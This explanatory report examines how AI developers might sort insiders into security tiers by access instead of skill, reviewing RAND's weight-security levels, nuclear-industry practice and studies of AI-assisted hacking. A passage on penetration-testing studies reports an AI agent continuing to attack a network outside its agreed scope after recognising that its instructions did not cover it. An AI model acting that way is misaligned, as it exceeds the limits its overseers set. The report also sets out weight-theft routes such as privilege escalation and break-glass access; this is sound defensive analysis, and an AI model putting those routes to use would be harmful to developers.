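# Defining insider tiers at AI developers by access rather than technical skill

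## What is an insider tier, and what can it be based on?

An insider is anyone an organisation has given access to its premises, systems or information. An insider tier is a category of insiders whom the organisation treats as posing a similar level of risk and places under the same controls. Banks have long used such tiers. Every employee can enter the branch, but only a few can enter the vault, and opening it may take two of them together.

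Companies that build advanced AI have the same problem, but the asset they need to protect is a set of computer files. Employees need these files for their daily work, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals. It is not settled how these companies should define their insider tiers. One approach ranks insiders by how capable an attack they could mount, and another by what they can access.

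### Model weights, and why insiders start close to them

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its tasks well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors.

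A thief skips nearly all of that cost. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, pointed out that someone who holds the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training) to use the model. RAND priced the computing power at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many researchers and engineers need to know it, and one of them could memorise it and take it elsewhere. A thief might also infer it from the weights. The weights are easier to guard because those of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice, and because most people who use them at work don't need to read the whole set.

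A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. While the model runs only on the developer's own machines, the developer can block harmful requests, watch for misuse and repair a flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with weights that developers publish on purpose. They note that a website can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep them and post them elsewhere, and a little further training can remove the model's safeguards. Theft would bring similar risks, and the stolen model would probably be more capable, since models with unpublished weights are on average more capable than those with published weights.

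Few cases have been publicly documented so far. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who already had a copy does not count as theft. Insider controls are meant to prevent that kind of leak too, so the distinction matters little to a security team.

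An outsider who wants the weights has to get in first. RAND listed 38 methods that could help, from tricking staff into giving up passwords to exploiting unknown software flaws, and most serious attempts would combine several. An insider already has a working account, a badge, a company laptop and colleagues who answer questions. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guidance for nuclear sites, warns that insiders can pick the most vulnerable target and the best moment. They can also spread a theft over a long period, taking amounts too small for the measuring equipment to register.

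The 32 experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed that the risk from insiders is significant and deserves significant effort, though they disagreed about a good deal else, especially physical intrusion, spying and other attacks outside ordinary computer security.

### Who counts as an insider

Definitions of an insider vary slightly. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes a repair person with a badge, a vendor with a network account and an engineer who left last year. The IAEA requires authorised access, but it also includes contractors, inspectors and emergency crews who enter a site from time to time, and says an insider can hold any position. For an AI developer, a contractor who maintains the servers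 may therefore matter as much as a senior researcher.

Insiders cause harm in different ways, and the differences affect which controls help.

A malicious insider chooses to do harm, for gain or out of a grievance. CISA gives the example of employees who want to "get even" after missing a promotion or losing their job. Some malicious insiders act alone, while others work with an outside group that has recruited them, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

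A coerced insider also acts knowingly, but under pressure such as blackmail. The person may have passed every background check and had no wish to harm the employer before being threatened.

A careless insider intends no harm. CISA separates negligence, such as holding a secure door open for a stranger or ignoring messages to install a security update, from accident, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. Outsiders exploit both. An employee who clicks a link in a forged email may give an outsider access to their account without ever finding out. The IAEA calls such a person an unwitting insider.

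From here on, this report covers only deliberate misuse of access, whether the insider acts willingly or under threat. Training and better-designed software can prevent many careless mistakes, but they do little against someone who knows the rules and means to break them.

A recent case gives some idea of what deliberate misuse can look like. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the man, an engineer, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports further allegations from the complaint that he used a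 productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and asked a chatbot about building a recorder. The law presumes him innocent, and the charge concerns conversations, not model weights. Still, if the account is right, an engineer with ordinary permissions got into a room they did not cover, and had some help from AI with the technical part.

### What a tier can rest on

The IAEA names access, authority and knowledge as three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders. An insider can do damage with only one of them. Technical skill, motive and outside backing also make some insiders more dangerous than others. An organisation could in principle base its tiers on any of these six factors.

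Access is the most concrete basis for an insider tier. For example, an engineer whose account can open the storage system that holds the model weights has access to them, while a recruiter whose account can open only personnel files does not.

Authority is the power to change things or to have other people change them. The IAEA's example is a headquarters manager who rarely visits the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends nuclear material to an outside address. At an AI developer, a manager who approves requests for access to the weights is in a comparable position, even if they never open the files.

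Knowledge of the organisation covers what a person learns by working there. For example, an employee may remember that a team backed up the weights for a test two years ago and never deleted the copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way an attacker could get the weights, and a long-serving employee is more likely than an outsider to know where such a copy is.

Technical skill is the ability to carry out an attack that the organisation's systems should block. A security researcher who can find an unknown flaw in the company's software and write a program to exploit it has a lot of skill. An office manager who has never written code has very little, at least without help.

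The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as insider motives, alone or in combination. Large gambling debts give an engineer a reason to sell information that a contented colleague in the same job would not sell.

Outside backing means another organisation supplies the insider with money, instructions, tools or a buyer. In 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer who, it alleged, took more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China. An insider with such backing can get help planning the operation and has somewhere to take the files.

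An employer can see some of these attributes much better than others. It grants access and authority, so its records should show who has them, although the records may be out of date or may miss indirect routes to them. Knowledge builds up over time and leaves few traces. Job interviews reveal some of a person's skill when they are hired, but people keep learning. Motive can change after a divorce or a bad performance review, and an insider with a foreign sponsor will try hard to hide their motive.

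Frameworks can also combine several attributes. RAND's attacker categories, for example, form a single ranking based on expertise, money, staff, infrastructure and prior access.

### What a tier is for

Security teams use tiers to decide who gets which controls. Strict controls cost money and slow people down, so an organisation wants to reserve the strictest ones for the few people who could do the most damage. The IAEA calls this a graded approach. It recommends checking the identity and trustworthiness of everyone who applies for a job with access to a nuclear site, and repeating the trustworthiness checks during employment. Measures such as unannounced inspections and the two-person rule, which bars anyone from carrying out a sensitive task alone, suit some sites and jobs better than others. An AI developer might routinely monitor every employee's laptop, but require a second person's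 approval only when someone asks to copy the model weights.

A tier that is too broad puts hundreds of people under rules that make sense for a dozen, and some of them will look for ways around those rules. If the tier is too narrow, someone who could take the weights works under controls meant for people who could not.

Tiers also make a developer's security promises more specific. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI companies have publicly committed to protecting their weights against insiders and cybercrime groups, while others have made no public security commitment. But insiders can have very different levels of access. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 people, 30 of whom can read the complete weights. A promise to prevent theft by any one of the other 1,970 is far easier to keep than a promise to prevent theft by any one of the 30. A company that says only that it defends against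 insiders could be making either promise.

The nuclear industry puts the equivalent promise in writing as a design basis threat, which describes the insiders and outsiders an operator must design and test its protection against. An inspector needs this description to judge whether the site would stop those people, because it defines what passing the test means.

### Credentials and privileges

A developer enforces its tiers mostly through its computer systems. Four ideas from everyday computer security explain how, and a hotel can illustrate them.

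A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password, a code from a phone, or a long secret key that one program presents to another. In the hotel, it is the key card. The lock checks only the card, so anyone who picks up a guest's card can open that guest's door. Attackers therefore put a lot of effort into obtaining credentials. RAND's list includes tricking people into revealing them, guessing passwords, and finding keys left exposed.

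The privileges attached to a credential determine what it gives access to. The glossary entry *privilege*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a privilege as a right that gives its holder access to something otherwise restricted. Under the principle in NIST's *least privilege*, a system should give each user, and each program acting for that user, only the minimum that their assigned tasks require. For example, a hotel cleaner's card opens the rooms on one floor but not the office safe, so a dishonest cleaner or a lost card puts only that floor at risk.

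Privileges also differ in how long they last. Standing access stays in force until someone removes it, while temporary access expires, like a hotel guest's card that stops working at checkout. An engineer who needs to read the weights to repair a fault could have permission for two hours or indefinitely. Either allows the repair, but with standing access the engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's credential, can still read the weights long after the repair is finished.

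Privilege escalation means turning limited permissions on a system into wider ones without authorisation. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes the usual pattern. An attacker can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary account, but needs higher permissions to achieve their goal and gets them through software flaws or careless settings. Similarly, a hotel guest whose card opens one room might use an unattended card-printing machine to make a master key. An organisation that assigned tiers only by the access it had originally granted would put someone who had gained wider access this way in the wrong tier.

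### The proposal

The argument for AI developers to stop sorting insiders by skill is that if an ordinary employee can get expert technical help from an AI model, skill no longer separates dangerous insiders from harmless ones. On this view, developers should instead sort insiders by the systems, weights and credentials they can reach, and set each tier's controls to match.

Some of this matches current advice. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for AI companies to tighten controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The claim about skill is less established. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI material that CISA added to its insider threat guide in September 2026 dealt with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people and did not assess AI's role in insider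 incidents more broadly.

The proposal leaves open whether AI help makes up for an insider's lack of expertise or whether some attacks still require a specialist. It is also unclear whether access means only what a person's current permissions allow, or also what that person could obtain from there by asking, changing code or exploiting a flaw. Nuclear plants, biological laboratories and intelligence agencies have sorted their staff for decades, and their methods may or may not carry over to a company whose researchers expect to work freely with the models they build. A developer would also have to find out how far it can cut the number of people with access to the weights, or with the administrator rights that lead to them, before its work suffers. Some of what an AI company most wants to protect, such as its training methods, is in its employees' heads, where permissions can't restrict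 it.

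## Where do RAND's weight-security levels put insiders?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers on a five-step scale and puts insiders on the third step, with professional crime groups. It also lists 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, each designed to stop the attackers on the matching step. An AI developer that adopts these levels therefore also adopts the report's view of insiders, which takes up only a few lines.

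### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at companies developing the most capable AI models, eight of them in information security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six were national security officials who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, and only two specialised in insider threats.

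In the first of four steps, the team worked with the experts to sort attacking operations into five categories, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It then compiled the 38 attack methods. It included most of them because it found a real attack in which each had succeeded. It included a few AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, and a few methods used by states because several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

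Next, the team estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method. The experts gave first estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the results in workshops. The team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and chose protective measures for each. It started by placing each measure against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers had more than a slim chance of carrying out that attack, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

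### Five categories of attacker

| Category | Title | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, but no access to the organisation |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the organisation (insiders do have access) |
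| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

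The figures are rough upper limits. OC2, for instance, covers operations about as capable as one competent hacker working for several weeks, or somewhat less capable. OC5 covers only the handful of top-priority operations run by the most capable states, while the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that a single ranking simplifies the differences between attackers. They also made the ranking cumulative, so attackers in each category can do everything those in lower categories can. This is reasonable for outsiders, since ten professionals with $1 million can do whatever one hacker with $10,000 can. Insiders fit this ranking less well. A payroll clerk has a badge and a company account, which the lone hacker lacks, but probably can't write the hacker's software, so it isn't obvious which of them should rank higher.

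### Why insiders share a category with crime groups

Most of the OC3 definition describes the ten professionals, who start with no access to the organisation. A further sentence adds insiders, such as "a senior member of the organization's research team", who have "significantly less resources and expertise" than the outside groups but "significant access to sensitive organization resources". Nevo and colleagues also listed disgruntled employees among typical OC3 attackers, alongside world-renowned criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies.

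The definition therefore already treats access as a substitute for skill. The senior researcher can't match a crime group's hackers but doesn't need to, because much of the hackers' work is gaining access that the researcher already has. Based on expertise and money alone, many insiders would have been in OC1 or OC2.

But the definition makes this trade for all insiders alike. It assumes they all have significant access, and it doesn't separate the senior researcher from a recruiter who has no access to the weights. OC1 and OC2 both exclude attackers with prior access to the organisation, so there is no lower category for a new intern. There is also no higher category for an administrator who can open every storage system.

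The main exception is an insider who works for a foreign intelligence agency, because the agency's operation would fall in OC4 or OC5. This exception depends on the insider's sponsor rather than their access, so two engineers with the same job and permissions could fall in different categories if only one of them works for a foreign government.

In a footnote, Nevo and colleagues called OC3 more diverse than the other categories. They explained that robust protection against crime groups and robust protection against insiders take a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so they put both sets into SL3. They also noted that controls on employees hinder outsiders who pose as employees or take over an employee's laptop.

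This reasoning helps a company decide how to spend its security budget next, but it doesn't establish that the two groups are equally dangerous. It also depends on which insider the company has in mind. Ordinary access controls may be enough to keep the recruiter away from the weights, but the senior researcher is much harder to stop because the job involves working with them.

Experts told Nevo and colleagues in interviews that even well-protected systems may give a few people "break glass" access, meaning emergency or administrative access to very sensitive material, such as all the relevant encryption keys. These people may work in the legal department or in the team that keeps the software running. The RAND team was particularly worried about this route because it bypasses many defences, and because some of these departments are not technically minded and so are easier to attack. OC3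 includes both the senior researcher and a lawyer with access to the keys, although the lawyer has less technical expertise and possibly more access.

### What each security level does about insiders

An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL2 system can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 should stop crime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. Nevo and colleagues were more cautious about SL5, which they said could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, they thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below. They offered these lists of measures as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard for formal compliance.

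A developer at SL1 expects employees to keep sensitive information on company systems and trusts them to do so. It gives people only the privileges they need, but it assigns those privileges by a few broad roles, such as engineering or human resources.

SL2 is considerably stricter. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, employees need a physical security key to reach them, and the system records every sensitive interaction. But everyone on the relevant development team can still have access. Nevo and colleagues left insiders out of SL2's threat model (the description of the attackers it should withstand) and warned that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A developer could fully meet SL2 and still have little to stop a researcher from copying the weights, although it would probably have a record of the copying.

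SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders. At this level, the security team has to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Attackers may be employees, know of software flaws that nobody else has found, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

At SL3, the company checks every employee's background and rescreens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Staff also learn what suspicious behaviour looks like and how to report it. Nevo and colleagues supported this measure with a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The company also limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights, and requires them to work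 through permitted interfaces, which make copying difficult.

Several of these controls depend on what a person can access, which means RAND's team sorted employees by access when it chose protective measures, even though it treated them as one group when it ranked attackers. The single category therefore does less harm in practice, since a developer that follows the SL3 list will treat the recruiter and the researcher differently. But a promise to stop OC3 attackers still doesn't specify which insiders the developer has prepared for.

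The measures against insiders continue above SL3. SL4 adds a more advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. SL5 requires supervision for everyone with physical access, and its rules on moving data should prevent even authorised people from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. These extra measures make more sense if some insiders are harder to stop than the typical OC3 attacker, either because they are backed by a state or because they have more access than SL3 can safely contain.

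### What the feasibility scores reveal about insiders

Nevo and colleagues scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Three of the 38 methods are especially relevant to insiders.

| Attack method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
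|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding illegitimate access, such as by privilege escalation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These estimates assume the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the 5 for privilege escalation doesn't mean that a crime group has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model. The estimates also depend on whether the weakness exists at the target and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of exploiting it.

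Each score applies to a single operation, so a low score can still matter if many people try. If ten attackers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, which would score 1, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

The first row covers attackers who turn a foothold into wider access. In the attack on the Sands hotel company, for example, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. A competent hacker working alone has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of gaining wider access this way, and the best OC3 attacker has a more than 80 per cent chance.

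Bribery means paying or persuading someone to help. The briber can hide who they are and make the task look harmless, for instance by paying an employee to try out a new product. The score rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, where attackers have the money and organisation to recruit someone.

In candidate placement, a sponsor trains someone before they apply for a job and helps them become a strong candidate. This is slow and expensive, so the score stays at 1 until OC4. Under the starting rule for assigning measures, protection against planted employees would first appear at SL4.

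None of these rows shows what an insider can do alone. The scores for bribery and candidate placement mainly concern an outside sponsor's chance of getting an insider. Privilege escalation is more relevant, but Nevo and colleagues scored each category by the member most capable of that attack. In OC3, that could be a crime group or an insider, and the table doesn't record which.

Suppose ten professional hackers have a 90 per cent chance of escalating their privileges and a typical employee has a 10 per cent chance. OC3, which covers both, gets a 5. The odds could also be reversed, since the employee starts with a valid account and the hackers have to break in first, and OC3 would still get a 5. A security team would want to respond very differently to these two situations.

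Low scores are more informative about insiders, because each score describes the most capable attacker in the category. OC3 scores 1 for side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from by-products of computing such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. That score implies that an insider in the category also has no more than a 20 per cent chance of success.

Nevo and colleagues noted that insider threats span many of their nine groups of attack methods, not only the group that contains bribery and extortion. An employee might exploit a software flaw, find a forgotten copy of the weights or plug a device into a server, so the rows about people don't cover everything insiders can do. To cover it, the experts would have had to score insiders separately on all 38 methods, and probably score more than one kind of insider, since a recruiter and an administrator would get different scores.

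The scores also summarize opinions, not measured success rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so a typical row reflects fewer than 32 views. The experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, but they disagreed about bribery, among other subjects. All the estimates describe 2024. The team marked some methods as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and password guessing, but not privilege escalation.

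### The definition since 2024

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgments and add to the appendix on attack methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that go into building AI models. It reprinted the five operational capacities in full, without changing the sentence that places insiders in OC3 or the footnote that justifies it. It also kept the five security levels as defined, but renamed them weight security levels to distinguish them from a new set for know-how.

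RAND was therefore still using the single insider category in July 2026. This is only weak evidence that its researchers had reconsidered the category in light of better AI and decided to keep it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wanted to apply an existing framework to a new asset, so they assumed the same attackers and changed the protective measures. They also held their main expert workshop in May 2025, more than a year before publication.

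*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written outside RAND for a non-profit task force, builds on the same scale. It keeps the description of OC5, with its 1,000 people and $1 billion, as the main outside threat. For a developer's own staff, it adds five separate levels based on each person's access to the protected models and critical infrastructure.

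## Does widely available expertise make skill a poor basis for tiers?

The SL5 draft sorts a developer's own staff by access. The argument for doing the same everywhere runs as follows:

1. An insider tier is useful if it separates people who pose different levels of risk.
2. AI is narrowing the differences in technical skill between employees.
3. Employees still differ widely in what they can access.
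4. Developers should therefore define insider tiers by access.

The claim about AI is the newest and the easiest to test, but the other steps also depend on assumptions that don't always hold.

### What a useful tier has to separate

The risk an insider poses depends on how likely they are to attempt a theft and how likely they are to succeed. Motive mostly affects the likelihood of an attempt, while skill and access mostly affect the chance of success. When only a specialist could get from an ordinary work account to the model weights, a company could reasonably focus on its specialists and worry less about everyone else.

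Tiers should do more than separate people by risk. The company also has to be able to tell who belongs in each tier, and the tier should help it choose a control. Suppose a researcher who reads the weights every day and a lawyer who holds emergency encryption keys are equally likely to steal a model. The company might limit how much the researcher can copy, but require a second person to release the lawyer's keys. It could choose these controls if it knew what each person can access, but not if it knew only that they pose equal risk. This advantage of access tiers doesn't depend on AI.

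### How far AI narrows the differences in skill

Researchers usually measure how much AI helps with hacking by having people or AI systems attack a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading chatbots of 2025. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without AI, and most of the gains were statistically insignificant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, running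 models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people with experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours. The testers with AI averaged 65.95 on a scale that gave more points for more serious weaknesses, and those without AI averaged 26.75. In the AI group, 65 per cent reached the internal network, compared with 15 per cent in the other group.

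Sperisen and colleagues show that, with AI, someone with no training can now complete exercises that technically trained people using chatbots could not complete a few months earlier. But experts can use the same tools, so novices haven't necessarily caught up with them. The company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking competition. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company found sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less-skilled ones.

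For insider tiers, how far experts remain ahead of novices matters less than whether a company's defences would stop a novice with an AI agent but not an expert with one. In that case, skill still separates harmless employees from dangerous ones, but it is little help in assigning tiers if the defences would stop neither, however far ahead the expert is.

Most practice networks have nobody defending them, so they probably make AI look more effective than it would be against a well-run company. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested this by adding AI defenders. AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended networks, but only 0 to 55 per cent on defended ones. In one military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent.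 These tests used models from early 2026, and both attackers and defenders have better ones now.

Human judgement also mattered in the study by Yu and colleagues. Without a human partner, the same AI agent scored 76 points but never reached the internal network. In one session with a human tester, the AI concluded that it had exhausted its options. The tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually got in. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

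An insider needs less help than these testers did, because they start inside the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that also begin after the attacker has gained initial access. In these, a version of Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, completed the attack on one simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and on another in 3 of 10. AISI estimates that models anyone can download lag behind the most capable ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the latest jump in ability.

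Employees of an AI developer may get this help before the public does if they can use unreleased models. They may also have versions with fewer safeguards. That could matter because, in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those participants needed at least three follow-ups.

Skill has therefore become a poor guide to what an employee could do on an internal system that nobody watches closely. There is less evidence about closely monitored systems, where what employees could do may still depend on their expertise.

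### Access still differs, but it can change

An AI agent doesn't automatically give a recruiter a researcher's permissions. If 30 of a developer's 2,000 employees can read the complete weights, giving everyone a better AI agent doesn't by itself increase that number, because the other 1,970 still have to get past the access controls.

Some experimental evidence suggests that access matters even when the attacker is an AI system. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every successful move from one part of a network to another relied on credentials. Someone who already holds the right credentials can skip the work of obtaining them.

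But an attacker who collects credentials gains more access than they started with. If AI makes collecting credentials easier, it also reduces the difference in access between the recruiter and the researcher.

### What happens when barriers get easier to pass

A barrier here is anything that stands between a person and a usable copy of the weights, such as a storage system they can't open or a program that blocks large downloads. If an insider faces *k* barriers, has the same probability *p* of passing each one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing them all is *p* to the power *k*.

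An engineer who works near the weights might face one barrier, while a recruiter might face three. The table shows their chances of success for different values of *p*. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of these probabilities for an AI developer.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Engineer (one barrier) | Recruiter (three barriers) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 to 1 |
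| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | About 11 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | About 2.8 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | About 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

When barriers are hard to pass, two extra ones make the recruiter 100 times less likely to succeed than the engineer. When *p* is 0.6, the engineer is less than three times as likely to succeed, and the difference disappears as *p* approaches 1.

The same formula applies to skill tiers. Suppose two recruiters each face three barriers. One is a novice with a 0.1 chance of passing each barrier, and the other is a trained hacker with a 0.6 chance. The hacker is 216 times as likely to get through all three. If AI raises the novice's chance to 0.5 and the hacker's to 0.7, the ratio falls below 3 to 1. The argument is right that widely available expertise weakens skill as a basis for tiers, but such expertise also weakens access tiers wherever the barriers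 between them are technical.

It also changes where most of the risk lies. Suppose the 30 people with access to the weights each face one barrier, the other 1,970 employees each face three, and everyone is equally likely to attempt a theft. At a *p* of 0.1, the larger group accounts for about 40 per cent of the expected successful thefts. At 0.6 it accounts for about 96 per cent, because it has so many more people. A developer that applied its strict controls only to the 30 would then leave out the group that accounts for most of the risk.

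Real barriers aren't always independent. One administrator account might open all three systems in the recruiter's way, which would make the recruiter's chance of getting through closer to 0.1 than to 0.001. Access tiers based on counting barriers would then understate the risk the recruiter poses.

Repeated attempts can also make up for an AI agent's unreliability. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, someone who could run it ten times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. Good monitoring lowers the chance of success partly by limiting how often an insider can try.

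Employees who use the same AI may also tend to find the same way into a system. Yu and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network had first got in through the same application. A developer could benefit from this by running the AI itself and fixing the weaknesses it finds. If it doesn't, hundreds of employees may be able to exploit the same weakness.

### Barriers that expertise doesn't remove

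Some barriers stay difficult however much technical help an insider has. An insider can't copy weights over a connection that doesn't physically exist, and a better AI agent doesn't give them a key held by a second person.

Suppose one of the recruiter's three barriers is another person's approval, which the recruiter has a 0.05 chance of getting regardless of technical ability. The engineer doesn't need approval and faces one technical barrier. If *p*, the chance of passing each technical barrier, is 0.6 for both, the engineer's chance of success is 0.6 and the recruiter's is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.018, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Even if both are certain to pass every technical barrier, the engineer is still 20 times as likely to succeed.

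Access tiers therefore stay informative if barriers of this kind separate them, but tiers separated only by software permissions become less informative as AI gets better at bypassing those permissions.

A control that appears to rely on people or physical limits may also depend on software working correctly. If a program checks whether a colleague has approved a request, a flaw in that program may let someone skip the approval. A cap on how much data can leave a system has the same weakness if an administrator can change it in a settings menu.

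People who give approval also make mistakes. In one session that Yu and colleagues recorded, the AI suggested testing a network outside the agreed limits, and the tester selected that option. The AI treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the original instructions didn't cover the network. A busy manager could similarly approve an employee's request without working out what it would allow.

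Access should replace skill as the basis for tiers only if developers also consider what separates the people in one tier from the assets in the next, and whether an expert could get past that barrier. A further problem is how to define access when people can widen their own.

### Skill in avoiding detection and using the weights

One objection is that reaching the weights is only part of a successful theft. The insider also has to avoid getting caught and use the copy, and both could take skill that AI doesn't fully supply.

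Some evidence supports the point about detection. Yu and colleagues told their testers which networks they could attack, and 15 of the 20 with AI strayed outside those limits, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 out-of-scope attempts, most of them by four people, while the other group made 8. In a real company, such activity could trigger security alerts, and a novice might not notice it because following what the agent is doing takes some expertise. AI could therefore make an unskilled insider both more capable and more conspicuous. The study didn't measure whether a security team would have caught anyone.

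But how much an insider has to hide also depends on their access. A researcher who opens the weights every day can prepare a theft while appearing to do normal work, whereas a recruiter who tries to open the same storage system for the first time stands out, however skilfully they do it. The risk of detection is a reason to give skill some weight, but it is also a reason to base tiers on access, and the barrier calculation leaves that reason out.

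The point about using the weights is weaker. Running a stolen model takes computing power and some technical knowledge, but an insider working for a foreign government or a rival company can leave the running to them, and someone who wants to publish the weights doesn't need to run the model. Skill matters most for an insider who acts alone and wants to use the model, and AI can help that person too.

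### Whether motive matters more

Most employees with access to valuable assets never steal them. A trusted engineer who can copy the weights may pose less risk than a resentful colleague who would have to get past two more barriers to copy them, so sorting people by motive might seem better.

Widely available expertise makes this objection stronger. The risk an insider poses is roughly the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed. If almost anyone who tried could succeed, differences in risk between employees would come almost entirely from how likely each was to try.

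Motive is hard to see and can change suddenly, especially under threat. It also depends partly on access. A foreign intelligence agency that wants the weights has more reason to bribe or threaten an engineer who can copy them than a recruiter who can't, so the company has reason to watch the engineer more closely, even if both are equally loyal today. The difference would shrink if AI made the recruiter nearly as useful to the agency.

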